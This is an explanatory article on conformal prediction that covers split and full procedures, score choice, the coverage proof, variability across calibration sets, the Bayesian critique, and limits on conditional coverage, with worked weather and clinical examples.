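# Conformal prediction and the limits of distribution-free coverage guarantees

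## What does conformal prediction do?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses in advance. For example, if a weather model forecasts 18 degrees, a conformal procedure might return a range of 15 to 21 degrees. If the user chose a rate of 80%, the ranges the procedure produces contain the true temperature at least 80% of the time. The model can be anything from a straight line fitted to twenty points to a large neural network. The user does not need to assume the model is correct or know what distribution the data follow.

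Most models return a single best answer, and any estimate they give of their own accuracy comes from the same model, with the same faults. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use the example of an image classifier. For each picture, its outputs add up to one and look like probabilities for the possible labels, but they aren't guaranteed to behave like probabilities. A classifier that fits its training pictures too closely may assign 0.9 to labels that are right far less than 90% of the time. People usually handle this by expecting new predictions to be about as accurate as past ones, as Shafer and Vovk (2007) observe in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, and conformal prediction makes that rough expectation exact.

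### The basic terms

Conformal prediction returns a *prediction set*, a set of possible answers, instead of a single answer. When the answer is a number, the set is usually an interval. The user chooses the *error rate* α, the maximum allowed probability that the set misses the true answer. *Coverage* is the probability that the set contains the true answer. The target coverage is 1 − α, so it is 90% when α = 0.1. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write the goal as P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where X is the input of a new case, Y is its true answer and C(X) is the prediction set. Statisticians call this *marginal coverage* because the probability is an average over new cases and over the data used to set up the procedure.

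To reach the target, the method needs a *calibration set* of n cases with known answers that were not used to train the model. It also needs a *score* that measures how badly a possible answer fits the model's prediction for an input (called a "nonconformity score" in the literature). The *threshold* is the largest score an answer can have and still be included in the prediction set.

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are together *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution Q are always exchangeable, because the probability that the first case falls in some set A₁, the second in A₂, and so on up to the last is the product Q(A₁) × Q(A₂) × … × Q(A_N), which does not depend on the order of its factors.

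Exchangeable data need not be independent and identically distributed, so exchangeability is the weaker assumption. For example, if you draw numbered tiles from a bag without putting them back, the draws depend on one another, since a tile drawn first cannot be drawn second. The draws are still exchangeable because every order of the tiles is equally likely. Hourly temperatures over a day are not exchangeable, because shuffling them removes the afternoon peak.

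### The split procedure

The most widely used version is *split conformal prediction*, which divides the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set. It has four steps.

1. Train the model on the first part, and fix the score.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases, using its true answer.
3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
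4. For a new input, return every possible answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a forecaster has nine past temperature forecasts that were not used to build the model, and their absolute errors are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2 degrees. The score is the absolute error, and n = 9. With α = 0.2, the formula gives k = 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 3.0. The prediction set therefore contains every temperature within 3.0 degrees of the new forecast. For a forecast of 18 degrees, this is the interval from 15 to 21 degrees.

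Asking for more coverage widens the interval. At α = 0.1, k is 9 and the forecaster reports plus or minus 4.2. At α = 0.05, the formula gives 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there are only nine scores. The threshold is then infinite and the interval includes every temperature, so it is correct but useless. A finite interval at 95% coverage requires at least 19 calibration cases. The formula uses n + 1 instead of n because it counts the new case along with the calibration cases, and the proof of the guarantee depends on this.

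Split conformal prediction measures the model's errors on calibration cases held out from training. Tibshirani (2022), in *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, explains why errors on the training data are not a good substitute. Training makes the errors on those cases small but doesn't do the same for a new case, so the errors are not exchangeable and the resulting intervals are generally too narrow. Fixing the model before calibration keeps the calibration errors exchangeable with the new error, however badly the model overfits. However, the split leaves the model fewer cases to learn from.

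### Choosing the score

The coverage guarantee holds for any score, even a bad one. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, each prediction set would be a random selection of labels, just large enough to contain the true one at the required rate. The choice of score determines whether the sets are useful, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the most important decision in applying the method.

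For a classifier, a simple score is one minus the probability it assigns to a label. With 500 calibration images and α = 0.1, k = ⌈0.9 × 501⌉ = 451. If the 451st smallest calibration score is 0.85, the prediction set for a new image contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with 0.60 on "fox squirrel", 0.25 on "grey squirrel" and little on anything else gets a set of two labels. An image with 0.97 on "fox squirrel" gets a set of one. This works even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate. If the classifier were overconfident, the true labels of many calibration images would have low probabilities, which would raise the threshold towards 1 and enlarge the prediction sets to compensate.

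This score can produce an empty prediction set, because an image whose probabilities are spread thinly over dozens of labels may have none above 0.15. An empty set is always wrong, but the guarantee still holds because it counts as one of the permitted misses. More seriously, Angelopoulos and Bates note that the score gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover too rarely on hard groups of images and too often on easy ones. They describe an alternative that scores a label by ranking all the labels from most to least probable and adding up their stated probabilities until it reaches that label.

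With numerical answers, the absolute error gives every interval the same width, plus or minus 3.0 degrees in both settled weather and a storm. One remedy is to divide each error by an estimate of how large errors tend to be for that input. The interval is then the forecast plus or minus the threshold times that estimate. In an example from Tibshirani where the noise varies with the input, plain split conformal intervals covered 89.7% of new cases with an average length of 1.247. The scaled intervals covered 89.9% with an average length of 1.105, and they were wider where the data were noisier.

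Another remedy starts from quantiles. The 10% quantile of tomorrow's temperature is the value that the temperature has a 10% chance of falling below. A model can learn to estimate quantiles directly from the input, and for α = 0.2 the range between its 10% and 90% quantiles would have the right coverage if the estimates were right. They seldom are. Romano, Patterson and Candès proposed a correction in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019). Their score is the distance by which an answer lies outside the estimated range, counted as negative when the answer lies inside:

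score = max(lower quantile − answer, answer − upper quantile)

Calibration on this score produces one threshold, and both ends of every range move outward by that amount. Suppose the model's range is 17 to 19 degrees for a settled day and 12 to 20 for a stormy one, and the threshold is 0.5. The intervals become 16.5 to 19.5 and 11.5 to 20.5. If the original ranges were too wide, the threshold is negative and the intervals shrink. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) counts this method among the most popular conformal methods. The variation in width comes entirely from the quantile model, and calibration corrects only the average coverage.

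A poor model makes the prediction intervals wider but does not reduce their coverage. Tibshirani reports simulations that compared five regression methods on 200 cases with 2,000 input variables each. Across three kinds of data, coverage stayed almost exactly at the 90% target for every method and tuning, while the average interval length rose and fell with the method's prediction error. Conformal prediction is therefore of little use without a decent model, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes it as typically working best when the practitioner already has one.

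### Where the method came from

Conformal prediction grew out of conversations at Royal Holloway, University of London, in the summer of 1996. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, recalls that Alexander Gammerman was setting up a machine-learning group there and that its first two recruits were Vladimir Vapnik and Vovk. Vapnik was working on support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary determined by a small number of training cases, the support vectors. Vovk had been a student of Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, where he studied what makes a finite sequence look exchangeable or like independent draws.

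Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published the first version of conformal prediction in 1998, in *Learning by Transduction*. They wrote that support vector machines predicted very well but gave no practical estimate of how accurate a prediction was. They added the new case to the training data twice, once with each of the two possible labels, and fitted the machine each time. If the new case becomes a support vector with one label, and support vectors are rare in that fit, the case looks out of place with that label. Confidence in the opposite label is then one minus the fraction of support vectors in that fit.

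They tested this on handwritten 2s and 7s from US postal data, with 800 training examples and 100 test examples. A prediction rule designed to maximise confidence made five errors and left one digit undecided, while the ordinary support vector machine made one error. So they kept the machine's predictions and attached the new confidence values to them, and conformal prediction has been used in roughly this way ever since. Vovk now describes the 1998 method as a primitive form, because its score could only be 1 for support vectors and 0 for everything else, and general scores followed soon afterwards.

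These early methods refitted the model for every candidate answer to every new case. Statisticians now call this *full conformal prediction*. It needs no separate calibration set but usually requires a lot of computation. In 2002, *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, by Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, introduced the split version, which trains the model once. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* with Vovk and Gammerman. The book, published in 2005, set out the theory in full.

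The method took another decade to spread more widely. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman brought it to statisticians' attention with papers in 2013 and 2014. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, then presented a general version that works with any regression method and keeps its coverage even when that method's assumptions fail. Machine-learning researchers took up conformal prediction from about 2020, and by 2022 Tibshirani spoke of thousands of new papers.

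### What earlier intervals assumed

Prediction intervals are much older than conformal prediction. In 1935 R. A. Fisher gave a rule for predicting the next number in a series from the average and spread of the earlier ones. The rule has exactly 95% coverage if the numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The textbook intervals for linear regression extend Fisher's rule and assume normally distributed errors around the line.

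Shafer and Vovk apply Fisher's rule to counts from 1900. Students of Emanuel Czuber drew balls from an urn of six, returning each ball after noting its number, and recorded how often ball 1 came up in every 100 draws. From the first 19 counts, the rule predicts that the twentieth will lie between 10 and 23, and the actual count was 16.

The split procedure also works on the same data. Ball 1 should come up 100/6 ≈ 16.67 times on average, so the model's prediction is 16.67 and the score is a count's distance from it. With n = 19 and α = 0.05, k is 19, so the threshold is the largest score, 6.67, which comes from a count of 10. The prediction set is again the whole numbers from 10 to 23. The two methods agree here because such counts closely follow a bell curve. The conformal calculation would still be valid, without changes, on strongly skewed data such as insurance claims, where Fisher's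 would no longer be justified.

Later statistical methods replaced the bell curve with weaker assumptions about the distribution. Nonparametric methods, for instance, commonly require it to be smooth, and many guarantees hold only in the limit of ever more data. Split conformal prediction is *distribution-free*, meaning that its coverage guarantee holds for every distribution the data might come from, and it holds at any n, even nine. A user who trusts a particular model of the data can still build the score on it. The intervals will be narrow if the model is accurate, and wide but with the same coverage if it is not. The method still assumes that the data are exchangeable, as Fisher's independent normal draws were.

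## Why does the coverage guarantee hold, and what exactly does it promise?

To prove the guarantee, we sort the n calibration scores together with the new case's score, computed with its true answer. The user fixed the model and the score function before calibration, so these n + 1 scores are exchangeable whenever the cases are. If no two scores are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so each rank has probability 1/(n + 1).

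The prediction set contains the true answer when the new score is no higher than the threshold, which is the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score has rank k or lower among all n + 1. At that rank at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot have passed the k-th. At any higher rank at least k of them lie below it, so it has. Therefore

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1), where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉.

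Rounding up to k adds less than 1, so coverage is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The forecaster's nine past errors ran from 0.3 to 4.2 degrees, and the threshold at α = 0.2 was the eighth smallest, 3.0. A tenth error can take any of ten ranks, and eight of them put it within the threshold, so coverage is 8/10, which matches the target. At α = 0.15 the formula gives 8.5, which rounds up to 9, so coverage is 90% rather than the 85% target. This overshoot shrinks toward zero as n grows. With 500 calibration images and α = 0.1, k is 451 and coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%.

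The formula uses n + 1 because the new error is ranked together with the n past errors. Suppose the forecaster had ten past errors, wanted 90% coverage, and took the ninth smallest as the cutoff because it covers nine of the ten. A new error would be among the nine smallest of the eleven with probability 9/11, or only 82%. The formula selects the tenth smallest instead, which gives coverage of 10/11, or 91%.

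In *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, Barber and Tibshirani (2025) give the same proof in terms of a bag. If we write all n + 1 cases on slips of paper, including the one whose answer is still unknown, and shake them together in a bag, someone who sees the slips but not their order cannot tell which is the new case, because under exchangeability it is equally likely to be any of them. The argument works whatever values are on the slips, so it needs no assumption about the distribution that produced them.

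Equal scores can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds, but they can push coverage above the upper bound. If every answer had the same score, for instance, every answer would be within the threshold and coverage would be 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues correct the upper bound by adding the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. Breaking ties at random removes the problem.

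### The floor on the error rate

A finite threshold has to be one of the n calibration scores, so k cannot be larger than n. This requires (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, or equivalently α ≥ 1/(n + 1). For any smaller α, the prediction set must contain every possible answer, because the new score has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the largest of all, and in that case the calibration scores put no limit on how large it is.

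This is why 95% coverage requires at least 19 calibration cases, 99% requires 99, and 99.9% requires 999. A better model does not lower these minimums, because they depend only on the target coverage. The requirement is hard to meet when the tolerable error rate is tiny, as it is for rare and severe failures.

The result is still fragile with the minimum number of calibration cases, because the threshold is then the largest calibration score and a single case determines the size of every prediction set. The forecaster's 90% interval is plus or minus 4.2 degrees only because the largest error in the calibration data was 4.2 degrees.

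### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction uses every labelled case for both training and calibration, so it doesn't need to split the data. It also trains on the new case, which keeps the scores exchangeable.

The new case's answer is unknown, so the method tries every candidate. For each candidate answer y, it adds the new input to the data with y as its answer, refits the model on all n + 1 cases, and computes all n + 1 scores from that fit. It then calculates the fraction of these scores that are at least as large as the new case's own:

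p(y) = (number of the n + 1 scores that are ≥ the new case's score)/(n + 1)

The prediction set contains every y whose conformal p-value, p(y), is greater than α. A low p(y) means the new case would look like an outlier among the others if y were its answer.

In a small example, four past temperatures are 14, 16, 18 and 20 degrees, the model predicts the mean of whatever data it is given, and α = 0.2. If the candidate is 25, the mean of all five numbers is 18.6, and 25 lies 6.4 away from it, further than any of the others. So p(25) = 1/5, and the method rejects 25 because this is not greater than 0.2. If the candidate is 19, the mean is 17.4 and 19 lies 1.6 away, while 14 and 20 lie further out, so p(19) = 3/5 and the method keeps 19. Repeating this for every number gives the interval from 12 to 22. A forecaster who instead measured how far the four temperatures lie from their own mean of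 17 would find a largest distance of 3 and report 14 to 20. That interval is too narrow because the mean was calculated from the four past temperatures without the new one, so it tends to lie closer to them.

The proof of coverage uses only the refit in which y is the true answer. There the model is fitted to all n + 1 real cases and treats them alike, so the new score is again equally likely to have any rank. The scores from the wrong candidates affect the size of the set but not its coverage. The fitting procedure must ignore the order of the cases, because giving more weight to recent ones, for example, would break the symmetry.

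Angelopoulos and colleagues treat split conformal prediction as a special case of the full method in which the score comes from a model trained earlier, so adding a candidate does not change the model. The full method usually gives narrower intervals than the split version for the same amount of data, but it requires fitting the model once per candidate, and a numerical answer has infinitely many candidates. Exact shortcuts exist for linear regression and a few other models. Otherwise, users try a grid of values or use the split version.

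### The luck of one calibration set

The 80% in the forecaster's guarantee is an average over all the sets of nine past errors that might have occurred. But the forecaster has only one such set, which gives a fixed interval of plus or minus 3.0 degrees. If 3.0 is too low because the nine days were unusually easy to forecast, every later interval will be too narrow.

For independent data with continuous scores, the size of this effect is known exactly. Replacing each of the n calibration scores with the fraction of the score distribution below it gives values that are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution. The procedure's true coverage, given its calibration set, is the k-th smallest of these values. It follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean, k/(n + 1), is the marginal guarantee. *Conformal Prediction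 via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail determines how often a user gets a calibration set that gives low coverage.

With nine errors and k = 8, true coverage falls below the 80% target for 44% of calibration sets, below 70% for about 20%, and below 60% for about 7%. Coverage varies less with larger calibration sets, since its standard deviation is approximately √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). The table gives the figures for α = 0.1.

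| Calibration cases (n) | k | Standard deviation of coverage | Coverage for the middle 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0.090 | 66% to over 99% |
| 100 | 91 | 0.030 | 84% to 95% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.009 | 88% to 92% |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 0.003 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

A user who wants protection against an unlucky calibration set can choose a higher threshold. With 100 calibration cases, the usual threshold, the 91st smallest score, gives true coverage below 90% for about 45% of calibration sets. Using the 96th smallest score reduces that to 2.4%, but makes the prediction sets wider because it raises average coverage to 95%. Samuel Wilks worked on guarantees of this kind, called tolerance regions, in the early 1940s. With nine cases, raising the threshold offers limited protection, because even the largest error gives true coverage below 80% for 13% of calibration sets.

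If the scores can tie, the Beta distribution no longer applies exactly, but a slightly looser bound still holds. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, gives a short proof of Vovk's result that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−2nγ²), true coverage is no more than γ below the target. For n = 1,000 and γ = 0.05, the probability of a larger shortfall is under 0.7%. Duchi also derives a sharper bound in which the typical deviation is proportional to √(α(1 − α)/n), the same rate as in the Beta formula, and notes that no one could estimate a predictor's coverage from n cases more accurately than this.

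Coverage measured on test data varies more than true coverage because the test set is finite too. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the number of covered test cases follows a Beta-binomial distribution, so measured coverage is more spread out than the Beta distribution of true coverage. With 100 calibration cases and 100 test cases at α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.042 for measured coverage and 0.030 for true coverage, so a measured coverage of 85% would be unremarkable. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the exact distribution of measured coverage for a batch of future cases, and its limit as the batch grows, assuming only exchangeability.

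### Other methods and one dataset

Full conformal prediction has the same average guarantee as the split version, but it lacks comparable protection against an unlucky dataset. Coverage can average 90% even if it is nearly perfect on nine datasets out of ten and almost zero on the tenth. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) proves that full conformal prediction can fail in this way unless we make further assumptions about the data or the fitting algorithm. In the split method, the calibration data affect only the threshold, which is unlikely to be far off because it is estimated from many independent scores. In the full method, the same data also shape the model, and if the fitting algorithm is unstable, small changes in the data can change the model drastically.

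The same paper reaches the same negative conclusion about the *jackknife+*, a compromise between the two methods. The jackknife+ fits the model n times, leaving out one case each time, and builds its interval from the n predictions for the new input and the errors on the omitted cases. It needs no data split and far fewer fits than the full method, but its average guarantee is weaker. Without assumptions, the best available bound on the error rate is 2α, so a user who asks for 90% coverage is guaranteed only 80%.

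A related method, *CV+*, needs less computation because it leaves out the cases in K groups instead of one at a time. Its average guarantee is also roughly 1 − 2α, but for CV+ the 2022 paper shows that nearly the same bound holds for most individual datasets if each group is large enough.

These negative results rely on specially constructed algorithms and do not show that ordinary ones behave this way. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) shows that full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ have a guarantee for the dataset at hand when the fitting algorithm is stable, meaning that small changes to the data change its predictions only slightly. But the failure in the 2022 paper's worst case can also occur with an ordinary algorithm. The 2023 paper cites a simulation in which the jackknife+ failed this way with linear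 regression, on a problem where the fitted line was very sensitive to the data.

### Coverage and set size

Random scores still give valid coverage, but the prediction sets can be very large. If a classifier has 1,000 possible labels and α = 0.1, each label has about a 90% chance of entering the set, so each set contains about 900 labels. A procedure that returns every label with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise has exactly 90% coverage without using any data.

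The upper bound on coverage doesn't exclude such cases, because it limits how often the set contains the truth, not how large the set is. For the absolute-error score, Angelopoulos and colleagues say that the intervals are no wider than needed to make up for the model's errors.

Coverage near the target is therefore poor evidence that a model is good. When researchers shuffle a dataset, calibrate on one part and test on the rest, the shuffling makes the cases exchangeable, so the theorem determines the expected coverage before they run the experiment. Such a test can reveal a programming mistake, but judging the quality of the sets requires comparing their sizes at the same coverage or examining how coverage varies across kinds of input.

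### What the percentage refers to

The forecaster's interval for tomorrow is 15 to 21 degrees. The 80% is the success rate of the procedure over repeated draws of nine calibration cases and a new one. The theorem does not give the probability that this particular interval contains tomorrow's temperature once the nine errors and tomorrow's forecast are known, so that probability need not be 80%.

A particular 90% prediction set may not have a 90% chance of containing the true label, because the guarantee does not apply to each input separately. This is obvious when a classifier's set is empty, and so must miss the label, or contains every label, and so cannot miss it. It is less obvious when the set has an ordinary size but the input is hard.

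*The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) compares the two possible readings. In the frequentist reading, probability is a long-run rate, and both the data and the new case vary from one repetition to the next. In the Bayesian reading, probability is a degree of belief about the new case given the data actually observed. Calculating a Bayesian probability requires a model of how the data arise and a *prior*, a distribution of belief over the model's unknowns before seeing the data. Conformal prediction uses neither, so it can't provide a probability of this kind.

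The disagreement is older than conformal prediction. In 1939 the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed that, given two measurements of a quantity, a third is equally likely to fall below both, between them, or above both. R. A. Fisher objected that these probabilities made sense only as frequencies over imagined repetitions, not as beliefs about the third measurement after seeing the first two. Bruce Hill later extended Jeffreys's rule to n measurements, which leave n + 1 gaps, each with probability 1/(n + 1). For the forecaster's nine errors, Hill's rule gives a 10% chance that tomorrow's error will be between 2.3 and 3.0 degrees, and a 10% chance that it will be above 4.2. The rank proof shows that the gaps are equally likely before anyone sees the nine values, but Hill's rule needs the additional assumption that they remain equally likely afterwards.

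### The Bayesian critique

Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, argue that conformal and Bayesian prediction differ in this additional assumption. Bayesian prediction produces a *predictive distribution*, a probability for every possible answer, which can be revised by the ordinary rules of probability as information arrives. Conformal prediction produces a set. Suppose the temperature has reached 17 degrees by noon. A Bayesian forecaster discards all daily maximums below 17 and rescales the remaining probabilities. A conformal forecaster can shorten the interval to 17 to 21, but the theorem guarantees no coverage rate for the shortened interval.

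Conformal prediction cannot be turned into a predictive distribution by adopting Hill's rule at every sample size, as Datta and colleagues show using a theorem that David Lane and William Sudderth proved in 1975. With ordinary probabilities, the overall chance of an event is a weighted average of its chances under the various possible circumstances, so it cannot be lower than all of them. Lane and Sudderth proved that any system of beliefs that follows Hill's rule at all sample sizes violates this principle for some event. A person who bet according to such beliefs would accept a collection of bets that each looked favourable but together guaranteed a loss. So no ordinary probability distribution over an endless exchangeable sequence has Hill's equal probabilities as its conditional probabilities at every stage. The rule is unobjectionable at any single sample size, and the contradiction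 arises only when someone uses it at all of them, as updating requires.

Datta and colleagues also argue that a conformal interval reflects the calibration population as well as the case at hand, so a user shouldn't carry it over to a new setting as though it were knowledge about the input. Suppose the answer is noise around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 + x for an input x between 0 and 1, and the model correctly predicts zero everywhere. One team calibrates on inputs spread evenly over the range, and another on inputs that are mostly small. The second team sees smaller errors and gets a lower threshold, so the two teams report different intervals for the same new input, even though the relation between input and answer is identical. A Bayesian who knew that relation would give the same prediction in both cases.

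Reducing data to ranks discards information. For some decisions, any rule that uses only the ranks has a higher expected loss than a rule that uses the full data, unless the ranks capture everything relevant.

### The frequentist reply

A frequentist can accept all of these theorems, because none of them contradicts the coverage guarantee. Datta and colleagues describe the guarantee as genuine and useful, and object only to reinterpreting the sets as beliefs. They also acknowledge that they show only that these failures can occur, not how often or how badly they affect real applications.

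Frequentists object in turn that a Bayesian 95% interval can be relied on to contain the truth 95% of the time only if the model and prior are right. Deliu and Liseo note that practitioners can rarely be sure that they are. When the model is wrong, actual coverage may be above or below 95%, and the gap can be large in complicated problems or with a strong prior. Coherent updating doesn't fix this, because a forecaster can update a bad model's probabilities correctly and still be wrong too often. This matters in practice when an outside party has to rely on the stated error rate. Deliu and Liseo give the example of clinical trials monitored by the US Food and Drug Administration, which must explicitly control error rates even when the design is Bayesian.

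So the dispute is mostly about which property a user needs, and two of the critics have since moved towards this view. In *Bayes with No Shame*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) compare several standards for judging predictions. The standard behind Bayesian methods is that no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. Another standard is coverage at a fixed rate with the shortest possible intervals. They construct examples that meet each of these standards but fail the other, though they add that this doesn't make the standards incompatible in practice.

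The two approaches can be combined. Deliu and Liseo use the Bayesian predictive distribution to score candidate answers, treating those with low density as poor fits, and then apply the conformal threshold. The resulting sets tend to be small if the model and prior are good, and average coverage holds even if they are bad, provided the data are exchangeable. Datta and colleagues similarly recommend using a probability model to represent beliefs and a final conformal step to check coverage. In the weather example, the forecaster would publish the conformal interval in the morning and return to the probability model at noon, when the thermometer reads 17.

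## Can coverage be guaranteed for each individual case?

Marginal coverage is an average over new cases, so it can hold even when the prediction sets fail badly for some of them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients on average but for none of those under 25. For example, if 4% of patients are under 25 and the ranges are right for 99% of the others, the overall rate is 0.96 × 0.99, or just over 95%.

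*Conditional coverage* rules this out by requiring the target rate at every input x:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

This probability is still an average over calibration sets and over the possible answers for a case with input x, but not over inputs. In the clinic, x is everything the doctor records about a patient, such as age, family history and symptoms. Marginal coverage is the average of this probability over all inputs, weighted by how common each input is.

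Coverage can be uneven in ordinary settings. Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 degree on settled days and 3 degrees on stormy days. Settled days make up 80% of all days. The table shows three kinds of interval that all have 90% coverage on average.

| Interval | Settled days | Stormy days | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same width every day | ±2.37, covers 98% | ±2.37, covers 57% | 2.37 |
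| Width proportional to the day's standard deviation | ±1.64, covers 90% | ±4.93, covers 90% | 2.30 |
| Shortest on average | ±1.87, covers 94% | ±3.42, covers 75% | 2.18 |

Only the proportional intervals have conditional coverage. The shortest intervals come from scoring an answer by one divided by its probability density given the input, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* proves that this score gives the smallest sets on average. It shortens the average interval by covering less often on stormy days, when extra coverage would add the most degrees to the interval.

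This forecaster knows how large the errors are on each kind of day. Distribution-free conditional coverage would have to hold without any such knowledge.

### The impossibility theorem

No procedure can guarantee coverage for each individual case with useful prediction sets when the inputs have a continuous distribution, meaning that no single value has a positive probability. Vovk proved this in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014. If a procedure has this conditional coverage for every distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input. The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues relies on a change to the distribution that is too small to detect from the data.

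1. Choose any input x and any answer y, however absurd. For a patient with a particular record, y could be a fall in blood pressure of 500 mmHg.
2. Let P be the true distribution. Define an altered distribution P′ in which a case comes from P with probability 1 − ε, and is the pair (x, y) with probability ε.
3. Under P, the exact input x has probability zero. Under P′, therefore, a case with input x always has the answer y.
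4. The procedure has conditional coverage for every distribution, including P′. So when the calibration cases come from P′, the set at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α.
5. A sample of n cases from P′ includes the added pair with probability at most nε. Otherwise it is just like a sample from P. So when the cases come from P, the set at x contains y with probability at least 1 − α − nε.
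6. This holds for every ε above zero, however small, so the probability is at least 1 − α.

Since y could be anything, every possible answer must have at least a 1 − α chance of being in the set at x. With α = 0.05, the set must contain on average at least 95% of any range of answers. For a range of 10,000 mmHg, that is at least 9,500 mmHg. The range can be as long as we like, so the set's expected length is infinite.

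A procedure that ignores the data and randomly returns either every possible answer or none would do just as well. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the theorem applies to every distribution with continuous inputs, not just to awkward ones. A smooth distribution and one with a hidden jump at x can produce the same data, so a procedure can't give short intervals on smooth data and long ones only where the answers change abruptly. It has to give long intervals for both distributions.

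A procedure may come close to 90% coverage at every input on many real datasets. The theorem shows only that nobody can guarantee this without further assumptions.

### The link to hypothesis testing

A similar limit applies when there are finitely many labels. If a classifier has distribution-free conditional coverage, its prediction set at any input value with probability zero must include, on average, at least a fraction 1 − α of all the labels. This is no better than random scores would give.

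*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* derives this from a general limit on statistical tests. Building a prediction set means testing each candidate answer and leaving out those the test rejects. Coverage means the test rejects the true answer with probability at most α. The size of the set depends on the test's *power*, which here is the probability that it rejects an answer picked at random.

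In 1955 Charles Kraft published a bound on power that he credited to Lucien Le Cam. The bound compares the distributions under which the test should rarely reject with those under which it should often reject. Power can exceed α by at most the gap between the probabilities that these two classes give to the same event. Here the gap is zero, because x almost never appears in the calibration data, so the data would look the same if the labels at x were random. The test therefore rejects a random label with probability at most α, and the prediction set keeps at least 1 − α of the labels on average. The impossibility is thus not specific to conformal methods.

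### Coverage for every large subgroup

A clinic might accept bad predictions for a few unusual patients as long as no large group receives them. Barber and colleagues considered the weaker requirement of at least 1 − α coverage within every subgroup of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of the population. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the doctor's ranges must be right at least 95% of the time in any group defined by the recorded information that includes at least a tenth of patients.

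One way to achieve this is to ask for marginal coverage of 1 − αδ. Every miss within a subgroup is also a miss in the whole population, so

P(miss | subgroup) = P(miss and subgroup)/P(subgroup) ≤ αδ/δ = α.

In the example, αδ is 0.005, so marginal coverage of 99.5% is enough. Even if every miss fell within the same tenth of patients, the error rate in that group would be 0.005/0.1, or 5%.

This solution is crude because it does not account for which patients are hard to predict. Yet Barber and colleagues prove that, with continuous inputs, no distribution-free procedure can do substantially better. The main step of the proof shows that coverage for every large group of inputs implies coverage for every large group of cases, even one selected by its answers.

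To see why, suppose the procedure receives 1,000 calibration cases and a new case, all picked at random from a list of a billion cases drawn from the true distribution. The picks almost never repeat, so they look just like fresh draws from the true distribution. But picking from the list is also a distribution, so the guarantee must hold for it too. No two cases on the list share an input, so each input identifies one case and its answer. A doctor could not normally define the group "patients who responded extremely to the drug" by inputs, but on the list, someone could define it by writing down those patients' inputs one by one. If the group makes up at least a share δ of the list, the procedure must cover it at a rate of at least 1 − α.

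If the prediction sets miss a share m of all cases, m must be less than δ, since otherwise a large enough group could consist entirely of misses. A group containing all the missed cases, plus enough covered cases to bring its share to δ, has an error rate of m/δ. This rate cannot exceed α, so m is at most αδ, and the procedure must have marginal coverage of at least 1 − αδ.

This short argument treats the prediction sets as fixed. The full theorem allows them to vary with the calibration data, and gives the lower bound

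expected length ≥ the smallest value, over c between 0 and 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ),

where L(q) is the shortest average length that someone who knew the distribution could achieve at marginal coverage q. Setting c = 1 gives the crude solution. Smaller values of c correspond to asking for even higher coverage and returning the empty set some of the time.

How much the subgroup guarantee lengthens the interval depends on how often large errors occur. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for everyone, going from 95% to 99.5% coverage lengthens the interval by 43%, from ±1.96 to ±2.81 standard deviations. For the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often, the interval becomes ten times as long. The minimum number of calibration cases also rises from 19 to 199. Someone who knew that the errors followed the bell curve could give every individual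 95% coverage with the ±1.96 interval, so the extra 43% is needed only because the method doesn't assume this.

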